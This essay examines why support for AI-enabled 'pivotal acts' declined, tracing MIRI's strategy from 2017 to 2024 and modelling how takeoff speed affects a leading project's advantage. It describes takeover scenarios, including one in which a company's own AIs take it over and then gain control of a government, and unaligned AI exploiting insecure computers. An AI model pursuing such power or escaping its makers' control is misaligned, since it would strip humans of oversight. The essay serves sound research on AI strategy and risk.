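# Why Support for Pivotal Acts Declined: Takeoff-Speed Beliefs and Legitimacy Objections

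## What a pivotal act is, and what has to be explained

A pivotal act is a deliberate action that decisively improves humanity's odds of surviving the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans in most cognitive work. In the usual examples, a single project builds a powerful AI before anyone else and uses it to stop all the others from building a dangerous one. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. In 2017 MIRI's strategy was to help bring about an AI that could carry out such an act, but support for pivotal acts later declined.

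People explain the decline in support for pivotal acts in two ways. One explanation is that researchers came to expect AI to improve gradually, over years, with several developers close behind the leader, so no project would ever be far enough ahead to act alone. The other is that they came to see pivotal acts as illegitimate, because a small group would be deciding the future for everyone. If the first explanation is right, support should return whenever people again expect a sudden leap, whereas if the second is right, support should mostly stay low.

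### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, defines the term as covering actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He called it a guarded term, one whose meaning readers should refuse to stretch, because researchers have a motive to do so. Suppose an applicant for an AI safety grant proposes a paper on robotic cars that put truckers out of work. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that this hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each step might be true, but the paper would still be one small input among thousands.

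Yudkowsky used the analogy of dealing from a deck in which a black ace is a superintelligence that ends everything and a red ace is a good superintelligence. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on much as before. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be pivotal either.

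His fullest example is uploading. A limited AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers still have to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, before anyone is safe. But at that speed they can do a century of work in less than four days, and they no longer have to race the rest of the world.

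Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. Because this left no precise term for the winning actions alone, researchers narrowed "pivotal act" to good events and put the disasters under "existential catastrophe". A passage from 2016 about pivotal events may therefore describe the end of the world without proposing any action.

The definition does not require one party to act alone. Arbital's borderline cases include a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies. Most people picked up a narrower meaning. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the term dates from 2015, but the post's author began to hear it only in 2020. It spread quickly when MIRI released a set of long conversations in 2021. People mostly learned it from context and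 never read the Arbital article. Some used it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, which does not meet the original definition. One commenter replied that a delay counts only if a further plan turns the extra years into lasting safety.

"Pivotal act" now commonly means a unilateral action with powerful AI, as in the question-and-answer page *What are "pivotal acts"?*. One example is systematically destroying computing hardware. "Unilateral" means that one project or state decides and acts without the consent of the people affected. So someone who says they reject pivotal acts may reject only the unilateral kind. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the idea, still wants humanity to change course sharply but objects to getting the whole change from a single agent.

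### Why Yudkowsky thought one was necessary

Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act depends on how AGI spreads. In a September 2021 text conversation with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, he assumed that in the best case only a few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and any one of them could destroy the world by making their AGI more intelligent. On this view, someone has to use that window to change the situation permanently. The act has to require AGI, because otherwise people could do it today.

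Yudkowsky made the same case in 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, with slightly different numbers. He wrote that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If every powerful actor held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Building a weak and harmless system would not help either, because it would not stop the next developer, six months behind, from building a dangerous one.

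Yudkowsky's usual example was to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. An AI would design self-replicating nanomachines, and its operators would release them into the open air to find and destroy the chips. He used the example to show how much power a pivotal act would need, not as a plan. He thought it needlessly hard to do safely, because the machines would have to operate in the open world, with far too many details to get right. The example also let him truthfully tell anyone who was outraged that he did not intend to do it.

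He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but that it was also outside the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics will entertain. So in 2021 the idea's main advocate accepted that any act strong enough to qualify would be politically unacceptable, and still thought that somebody had to perform one.

Others doubted the whole way of thinking. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argued that the concept pushes people to look for heroic interventions, whereas engineers make a complex system such as a nuclear plant safe mainly by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence. A defender of the concept answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that people cannot use a rule of thumb about complex systems to recognise an exception to it. This dispute is closer to one about takeoff, because layers of defence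 need time and warning to build. Neither side mentions authority or consent, so I would not count it as a legitimacy objection.

### What "takeoff speed" runs together

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The argument over pivotal acts mostly concerns a different distinction, between a gradual takeoff that lasts years and has visible intermediate steps and a fast takeoff that lasts weeks or months and gives little warning.

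The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require deciding when AI reaches human level. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts gives a companion condition, an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which Christiano treats as ordinary growth, doubling takes more than twenty years. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would therefore involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

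The test measures economic growth, which can lag behind the technology. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), another of the MIRI conversations, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody abruptly died. He argued that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test can also fail when AI progress is steady, if AI is a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI makes up 1% of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays constant. Total output rises 9% in the first year, 83% in the second and about 450% in the third. The first one-year doubling is under way before any four-year doubling has finished, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

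The phrase "takeoff speed" covers three separate questions: how fast capability grows, whether it grows continuously, and whether one project pulls ahead alone. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) already combined them in its opening sentence, where "fast takeoff" meant a breakthrough within a small group and the alternative was a continuous, widely distributed acceleration.

The speed of a takeoff is separate from its continuity. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes in its textbook that a fast takeoff can follow a predictable curve and that a slow one can include surprising breakthroughs. Tom Davidson's forecast is both continuous and very fast. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another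 year. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* guesses that a smooth takeoff would on average arrive at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because AI would be speeding up AI research all along.

Pivotal acts depend most on whether one project pulls ahead, because a unilateral act needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overrule every rival. In Christiano's description of the fast scenario, whoever builds AGI has that advantage. But continuous progress does not rule it out. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* includes a scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which no project makes a sudden jump but one still gains control, either by investing far more than the others or by turning a small lead into a large one.

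| Scenario | World changes greatly before AI reaches the critical level | One project suddenly jumps ahead | One project can gain a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's | Yes | No | Yes |

The row for Kokotajlo simplifies his view, since he has several scenarios in mind. It still shows that coming to expect a gradual takeoff does not by itself explain why people would stop believing in pivotal acts. A belief that nobody will get far enough ahead to carry one out would explain it.

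### The objections about legitimacy

A legitimacy objection concerns who acts, by what authority and at what social cost. It is separate from the doubt whether an act would work or whether anyone needs it. Critics of pivotal acts have raised five:

- **Authority and consent.** Nobody has given one project the right to destroy other people's property or to end their research.
- **Concentration of power.** A group that can overrule every rival in order to prevent a catastrophe can overrule them for any other purpose.
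- **Reputational cost.** The intention alone, once known, makes people who work on AI safety look dangerous.
- **Relations with other labs.** Developers who expect sabotage from a competitor will race harder and share less.
- **Relations with governments.** A state that learns of the plan may treat it as a threat, and seize the project and its AI.

### The question, and the evidence that bears on it

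Explaining the decline in support for pivotal acts means answering two counterfactual questions. Would support still have fallen if beliefs about takeoff had stayed the same? Would the shift towards expecting a gradual takeoff have been enough if nobody had raised the legitimacy objections? If the answer to both is yes, either cause would have been enough alone, and dividing the credit between them means little. If the answer to both is no, the decline required both causes.

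The last possibility is realistic. A researcher might have always disliked the idea of a private group overruling the world, and be willing to accept it only if the alternative were extinction. While she expects a fast takeoff, she sees no other way to prevent extinction, so she supports the plan despite her misgivings. Then she comes to expect a gradual takeoff. Treaties, regulation and shared safety work now look possible, and her old dislike leads her to oppose the plan. Asked why, she will honestly cite legitimacy, even though it was her view of takeoff that changed.

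Another possible explanation, besides takeoff speeds and legitimacy, is that people concluded nobody can build the necessary AI in time, since it must be both powerful enough to change the world and safe enough to use. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe and still strong enough to matter, and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. Someone persuaded of this may abandon the plan while still expecting a fast takeoff and thinking that a pivotal act would be justified if it were feasible. It therefore helps to distinguish two meanings of "support": thinking that the world needs a pivotal act, and thinking that anyone should set out to perform one.

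No single kind of evidence can settle why support for pivotal acts declined. The historical record shows the order in which arguments appeared and organisations changed course, but order alone seldom identifies a cause, because arguments about takeoff, legitimacy and alignment circulated among the same people in the same few years. Analysing the logic of the arguments can establish which conclusions depend on a fast takeoff, but not whether anyone reasoned that way.

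Stated reasons look like the most direct evidence, but they must be interpreted carefully, as the imaginary researcher shows. People also choose what to say in public. Yudkowsky used the GPU example partly to avoid naming the act he actually favoured. In a note added to the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, he asked readers not to summarise any of his replies as his main idea, because what he said depended on what the other person found hard to accept, and because guesses about his state of mind were often wrong.

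Comparing individuals avoids some of this difficulty. If someone expects a fast takeoff and still opposes pivotal acts, takeoff beliefs cannot fully explain that person's opposition. But such people are few, and many of them have argued with one another for years, so their views are hardly independent. Surveys reach far more people, but respondents may understand "slow takeoff" and "pivotal acts" differently, since researchers use both terms in several senses.

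Expectations of a fast takeoff returned in 2025 and 2026, and the proposals people made then offer something closer to an experiment. It is a poor experiment in one respect, because governments had become far more involved in AI by then and the leading labs had grown far larger. A proposal from 2026 therefore differs from one made in 2017 for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

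## Who held the plan, and when support fell

The leaders of MIRI supported pivotal acts more openly and for longer than anyone else. They published accounts of their strategy in 2017, 2020 and 2024, which let readers date the changes in their thinking and compare their reasons. Their most common reason was that alignment is hard and time is short. They did not say in any of the three accounts that they had come to expect a slower takeoff, or that a single project would lack the authority to act.

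### From a sovereign AI to a limited one

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how anyone would make such an AI friendly, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem.

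MIRI still meant to build the AI itself. In a 2011 video, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to make a Friendly AI and then making one, because somebody had to do it. He had in mind what Bostrom called a sovereign, a system that acts on its own to shape the long-run future. It would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, says he was already arguing against the plan in 2004.

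MIRI softened this commitment in 2013. Under its new bylaws, its purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, mainly through research, advice and raising awareness. It would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, hoped this would never be necessary but did not rule it out.

Over the next three years the leadership narrowed its target from a sovereign to a "task AGI", which carries out limited jobs that its operators choose. Yudkowsky started an Arbital article on task AGI in June 2015 and wrote up the pivotal act the same year. People close to MIRI remember a deliberate change of aim in 2016, though they are unsure of the year. The pivotal act gave a limited AI a job worth doing, because an AI that nobody can trust to run the future might still do one thing that gives humans time to work out the rest.

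MIRI staff illustrate the lower standard with the task of getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, without doing anything dangerous. They consider this very hard, but far easier than getting an AI to act on everything people value. So MIRI's leaders retreated to the pivotal act from a more ambitious goal because alignment is difficult.

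By then MIRI was also describing its own role more modestly. In a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, MIRI (2016) presented its research as a way to prepare the wider research community to design systems that people can align.

### The strategic background of 2017

MIRI (2017) published its reasoning in a fundraising post on 1 December of that year. Its method was to start from a good outcome, ask what would most likely have led to it, and repeat the question until the answer was something people could work on now. This gave eight steps, running backwards in time:

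1. In the long run, humanity works out what a good future is and brings it about. Nobody knows enough to do this yet, and anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Before that, humanity needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
3. Before the stable period can start, the acute risk period has to end. This is the time during which someone could destroy the world by building unaligned AGI.
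4. Ending it takes some technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have task-based AGI do a small set of science and engineering jobs.
6. This calls for a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with no more capability than those jobs need, because each extra capability makes alignment harder.
7. The project that builds it needs a large enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how its system solves problems.
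8. To make that understanding possible, leading researchers have to steer early towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

Steps 3 to 6 describe a pivotal act, although MIRI did not use the term in the post. That may be one reason the plan was public for years before many people heard the term. MIRI also left open who would act. It thought anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration might develop AGI.

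Some readers thought the list was MIRI's own plan and that the organisation intended to build the AGI. Staff replied that the list described what they would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI itself was working on the eighth step. Other readers misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible. Staff explained that developers should make alignment their top priority and also limit the system's capabilities. So in 2017, MIRI's leaders supported a pivotal act in the sense that they hoped a trustworthy project would perform one and did research that might help it.

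In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017 but made public only later, Yudkowsky complained that there were "literally zero projects" a researcher could join to serve the common good. He thought an adequate project would need a lead of about two years. He expected the leader to spend at least one of those years with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for even the minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone who stole the code could strip out the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. The project would therefore have to keep its research secret, even from major governments.

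Yudkowsky also worried about who would be in charge. He thought whoever operated the first task AGI would have to keep a veto over every later use of AGI, including uploading and human enhancement, because no limited system could defend against an unrestricted superintelligence. He wanted a board that would not object if the technical leaders prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. The safest arrangement he could imagine was a single global project with far more resources than anyone else, free of control by people like Trump or Putin or by the UN Security Council. He thought nobody could create a project like that, and that trying would only produce a more dangerous competitor. So he saw concentrated power as a serious risk while he still held the plan, but he tried to reduce it by choosing the right commanders and did not propose asking the rest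 of the world for permission.

### The research fails, but the need remains

The money MIRI raised in 2017 paid for a new research programme with more engineers. MIRI's spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it moved staff during the pandemic. MIRI kept most of the research private. The part that excited Nate Soares, the executive director, was a search for new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. In terms of the 2017 list, he was looking for a kind of AGI that people could understand and align.

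In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come and how hard they thought alignment was. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

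Soares was talking about timelines, meaning how soon AGI will arrive, not takeoff speed. Someone can expect AGI within ten years and still expect a gradual takeoff. Short timelines hurt MIRI's plan because they left less time for research, whatever the speed of the takeoff. The leadership had not come to believe that others would solve alignment through gradual trial and error. Soares added that the leadership remained quite pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from the rest of the field.

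In *AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky still argued that the first developers of AGI would have to perform a pivotal act. He would have accepted an AI that did this with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he did not expect anyone to achieve even that. He thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that in reality the first serious failure would kill everyone. He also argued that they could not practise the act itself, because somebody would notice before an AI had made a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs.

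He therefore still thought that the world needed a pivotal act, but no longer saw how anyone could perform one. He had not come to expect a gradual takeoff. In the same essay, he warned that AI would not, by default, develop slowly enough for people to react easily. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later and shorter version of the case, still gives as its first reason that AGI will probably outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". So belief in gradual takeoff cannot explain why people who never held it gave up on the plan.

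### The turn to governments

In 2023 MIRI made policy its top priority. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of reckless hands. If governments were unwilling, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project or impose a moratorium later. Communication would support the policy work, and research would probably rank below both.

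MIRI acknowledged in its 2024 update that it had previously put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, even though researchers had made little progress towards it. This was the pivotal-act plan, and MIRI had preferred it because getting governments to agree on and enforce a halt was obviously difficult. MIRI changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its attempts to persuade the public had gone better than it expected.

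The evidence for the second reason came from a few months of 2023. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still considered policy very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

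MIRI justified its move from secret projects to public agreements between states by what might work. It did not appeal to legitimacy, though it easily could have. The one dissent printed in the update, from Lisa Thiergart, was also about effectiveness. She thought MIRI could contribute most through research, and that in the next one to three years it would achieve more by influencing AI labs than by hoping for substantial regulation.

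MIRI kept the goal of ending the acute risk period but gave up on having one project end it with an aligned AI. It now hoped that humanity might take on a "megaproject" to do so, and in 2025 it proposed a treaty. A permanent, enforced halt might even meet Arbital's definition of a pivotal act.

Gradual AI progress may have weakened the case for acting alone by making governments easier to persuade, even among people who still expected a fast takeoff, though MIRI did not describe this effect. The public reaction that gave MIRI hope followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were well short of AGI but which millions of people could try. A gradual takeoff would provide warnings like this. MIRI's leaders could use the warning without changing their view of what happens after AGI, since a sudden final leap can follow years of visible progress.

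### The gradualist case and the order of events

Yudkowsky had known the case against a sudden takeoff for years when he described the idea of a pivotal act. In 2008 he debated it at length with Robin Hanson, an economist who expected AI to advance through many contributions across the economy and doubted that one small team would overtake everyone else.

The view became much more prominent among AI safety researchers from 2018. In February of that year, Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, and AI Impacts said it had found no convincing reason to expect an unusually large jump around AGI. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which he expected advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services. If so, there might be no single AGI for a project to build first.

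| Date | Pivotal acts | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | Hanson debates Yudkowsky |
| 2015 | Yudkowsky defines the term on Arbital | |
| December 2017 | MIRI publishes its eight steps | |
| February 2018 | | Christiano and AI Impacts publish their arguments |
| 2019 | | Drexler publishes *Reframing Superintelligence* |
| December 2020 | MIRI says its main research has largely failed | |
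| Late 2021 | The term spreads with the MIRI conversations | Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about takeoff in the same series |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin* | |
| 2023 | MIRI turns to policy | |

Most people who argued about pivotal acts probably met the term after Christiano had made his case for gradual takeoff. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the author recalls noticing the term catch on only in 2020 and 2021. Several later posts that link to it, from June 2022 to November 2023, have "pivotal act" in their titles. This timing is evidence against the simplest explanation for the decline, that researchers supported pivotal acts until the essays of 2018 persuaded them that takeoff would be gradual. If that were right, interest in the idea should have peaked by about 2018 and then faded.

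This is enough to reject the simplest version, but the evidence is limited. The recollection comes from one person, and links to a post can only show what happened after it was published. Growth in discussion also does not mean that support grew, since the discussion includes arguments against the idea, such as the criticisms Critch published in 2022 while the term was spreading.

The dates also don't show what would have happened without the essays. By 2021 many readers had probably already adopted the gradualist view, which may have stopped the MIRI conversations from persuading them. In that case the essays would have reduced support without causing a visible decline, because they kept people from ever supporting pivotal acts. Beliefs can also change years before anyone writes about them, especially in an organisation that keeps most of its work private. Finally, rapid progress in language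 models could have made gradual progress look more plausible, shortened timelines and alarmed the public at the same time.

### Holders, doubters and labs

The record clearly shows a decline in support only among a small group, MIRI's leaders. They held the plan, lost confidence in their way of making it work in 2020, and turned to governments in 2023. The reasons they gave at each step mostly concern the difficulty of aligning the necessary AI in time. It is less clear how many of MIRI's other researchers shared the plan, because the documents mostly record the leadership's views.

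Many other researchers never adopted the plan. Christiano is the clearest case, because he was close enough to MIRI to have joined in. In his 2017 document, Yudkowsky named Christiano as the only other person trying to solve alignment at sufficient depth, and said he would not rule out a project under Christiano's technical command. A few months later, Christiano published the best-known argument that no project would gain the sudden lead the plan depended on. Beliefs about takeoff can help explain why people like him never supported a pivotal act, but that does not explain why support fell.

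No leading AI lab publicly adopted the plan. Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, might have a chance if it closed off its research, tightened its security and changed who controlled the work. He considered OpenAI further behind. As he understood it, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build up a lead of about the necessary size until Elon Musk set off an arms race by helping to found OpenAI. This account is second-hand, and a company may want a lead for many reasons, so it is weak evidence that any lab meant to use one to carry out the plan. The labs' silence is also weak evidence that they had no such intention, since a lab that did intend to stop its rivals by force would have every reason to hide it from them and from governments.

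## How takeoff speed changes the case for a pivotal act

Takeoff beliefs can explain why people turned against pivotal acts only if the case for such an act depends on takeoff speed. Parts of it do. Yudkowsky made the case in essays and conversations, never as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Unless somebody stops the other developers, one of them will sooner or later build an unsafe AGI that destroys the world.
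2. One project will be far enough ahead of the rest to stop them.
3. That project's AI will become useful enough to stop the others before it becomes too powerful for its makers to control.
4. No slower remedy, such as treaties, regulation or shared safety research, will work in time.

If the danger is real and nothing slower will remove it, the world needs a pivotal act. To perform one, a project also needs a big enough lead and an AI that is useful before it is uncontrollable. MIRI's leaders still believed the world needed a pivotal act after they stopped expecting anyone to have a suitable AI. Someone can accept all four premises and still object on grounds of legitimacy, denying that any project has the right to act.

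A gradual takeoff weakens the claim that one project will be far enough ahead to carry out a pivotal act, because rivals a few months behind will have AI that is nearly as good. It also weakens the claim that slower remedies will fail, because governments and researchers get years of visible warning. But the danger remains, because a slow takeoff eventually produces the same powerful AI, and if developers are close together, more of them will have it. The speed of progress also doesn't determine whether AI becomes useful before it becomes uncontrollable.

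### A small model of leads and warning time

A simple model, whose numbers are all assumed, illustrates how large these effects could be. In the model, two projects improve along the same curve, the capability of each one's AI doubles every d months, and the leader is L months ahead. The leader's AI is therefore always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's.

The same doubling time, d, determines how much warning the world gets. Suppose people start to take the danger seriously when the leader's AI reaches some reference level, such as matching a good team of human researchers, and the AI can overpower everyone once it reaches k times that level. The warning then lasts d × log₂(k) months. If k is 16, that is four doubling times.

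With a lead of six months, the results are as follows.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage over the follower | Warning time (k = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 48 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 24 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 12 months |
| 1.5 months | 16 times | 6 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 months |

Capability grows smoothly in every row. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the points a millimetre away, but the slope as a whole is very steep.

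In this model, the leader has a 16-fold advantage when its lead is as long as the warning time, because the follower is then just reaching the reference level while the leader is at 16 times that level. If the warning is longer than the lead, the advantage is smaller. Revising the estimate of the doubling time therefore changes two premises at once, since a longer doubling time makes it harder for one project to act alone and easier for everyone else to find another solution.

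Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. In one crude model, each side draws random strategies in proportion to its capability, and the side with the best strategy wins. A side with twice its opponent's capability would then win two times out of three. AI agents playing the board game Hex roughly fit this model when one has twice the other's computing power. Under the model, the leader would win about 59% of the time with a 12-month doubling time and about 98% of the time with a one-month doubling time. A small difference in intelligence might matter far more or far less in war than in a board game. But few people who wanted to save the world would start a fight with a 59% chance of winning.

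The model leaves out several things that could shorten the lead. A rival might steal the leader's AI, which would reduce the lead to the time it needs to get the copy running. Rivals also learn from published research and one another's products. The leader might also slow down to make its AI safe. If it spends three months of its six-month lead on safety while its rival keeps going, its advantage falls from 1.4 to 1.2 with a 12-month doubling time, and from 64 to 8 with a one-month doubling time.

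Yudkowsky's 2017 plan had the leading project spend at least one year of its two-year lead on alignment. If it had one year left, its AI would be 4,096 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubled every month, but only twice as capable if it doubled every 12 months. The remaining lead would therefore give the project overwhelming power only if takeoff was fast.

### Whether one project can stay ahead in a gradual takeoff

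In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) challenged the idea that a gradual takeoff prevents any project from gaining overwhelming power. Even assuming, as Christiano predicted, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he saw a chance of 30% or more that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

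He argued from military history that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, could have defeated everyone in 1910. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years, or even four months, should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

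One objection was that a project could not get that far ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that every project can use what the world publishes, so the leader only needs more secrets than any single rival. He also thought spies would not get 10 to 100 times faster, because they would still be humans working inside human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb.

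Commenters questioned the historical examples. One pointed out that 1939 Germany depended on imported fuel and materials, so in 1910 its tanks would soon have run out of petrol. The commenter also noted that the United States had roughly a 30-year technological lead when it invaded Afghanistan, but the war still ended in political defeat.

Christiano objected that a project that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the money it could earn from them, while it still has to buy computers, energy and other companies' technology. If AI is already making the whole economy grow quickly, projects that trade will soon outgrow one that doesn't. But he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. His objection therefore counts more against a private lab acting alone than against a large state doing so.

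Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a leading project that keeps all its ideas secret can get further ahead in ideas while its lead in months stays the same.

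The small model above makes the same assumption as the two cars, but most of a project's progress actually comes from research that everyone can use. Kokotajlo considered a leader that discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. The public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars forward. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

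The correction matters for fast takeoffs too. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, a fall in doubling time from 12 months to one cuts the lead from six months to two weeks. The leader's AI is still only 1.4 times as capable as the follower's, but the warning time falls from 48 months to four. No project can then act alone, and there is hardly any time for slower remedies. So a return of fast-takeoff expectations would not by itself restore the case for a pivotal act. People would also have to believe that one project can keep most of its progress to itself.

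Kokotajlo still thought that a project might gain decisive power, and that one company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He imagined the company gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery rather than by fighting it, usually after the company's own AIs had taken it over. That could give someone enough power for a pivotal act, but it is mainly a description of how things could go wrong.

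Even in 2019, he hoped that a project with an aligned AI would choose to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects rather than take over the world. More recently he co-wrote *AI 2040*, a roadmap for delaying superintelligence that, according to Lawfare, relies on great transparency between the United States and China.

### Christiano's alternative: reducing risk piece by piece

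Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in 2022 that the whole idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act seemed misguided. He agreed with Yudkowsky about much of the danger and put the risk of humanity losing control in this way at about 20%. But he thought that aligned AI could make the world safer in several ways, none of which had to be decisive:

- It could advance alignment research, which would make it cheaper for other developers to build safe systems.
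- It could demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, which would give companies and governments a reason to be careful.
- It could use up what he called the "free energy", the unused opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. If aligned AIs have already fixed the insecure computers and developed the profitable inventions, a newcomer has less to seize.

He also thought that looking for one pivotal act gave people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI labs should do. Separately, he objected to the hard power that such a plan would give a lab.

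Christiano argued that people could delay the danger in the same gradual way. He found it plausible that, even without AI's help, a year of work on safety and governance could push it back by more than a year. If people could keep that up, the danger would never arrive, but a shorter delay could be enough to solve alignment.

One reader found this a useful clarification but thought it depended on takeoff speed. In a hard takeoff, an intervention has to prevent anyone from deploying AGI or be strong enough to counter a superintelligence, and the reader asked whether any series of small steps could do that. This looks difficult under the model. With four years of warning, researchers can publish several rounds of work, and governments can pass laws and correct them. In four months, they might manage one round of research and an emergency order. Christiano's alternative therefore shows most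 clearly how expecting a gradual takeoff can reduce support for pivotal acts, because it gives people something else to do.

Extra time helps only if people use it. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and accepted limits on gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks better. Governments greatly reduced acid rain, but they have not prevented climate change, and the main nuclear powers have never given up enough weapons to weaken their deterrents. A gradual takeoff could also make people complacent, since each year AI improves without a catastrophe seems to give them more reason to ignore the next warning. So someone with little faith in governments could expect a very slow takeoff and still think slower remedies will fail.

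Another objection was that small improvements still have to lead to a world that is safe from any system that starts to pull away. When growth is fast, small differences in growth rates soon produce large gaps. If one AI doubles its power every two months and the rest of the world doubles its power every three, the AI's power relative to the rest of the world grows 16-fold in two years. The critic thought that any measure able to prevent this would closely resemble a pivotal act.

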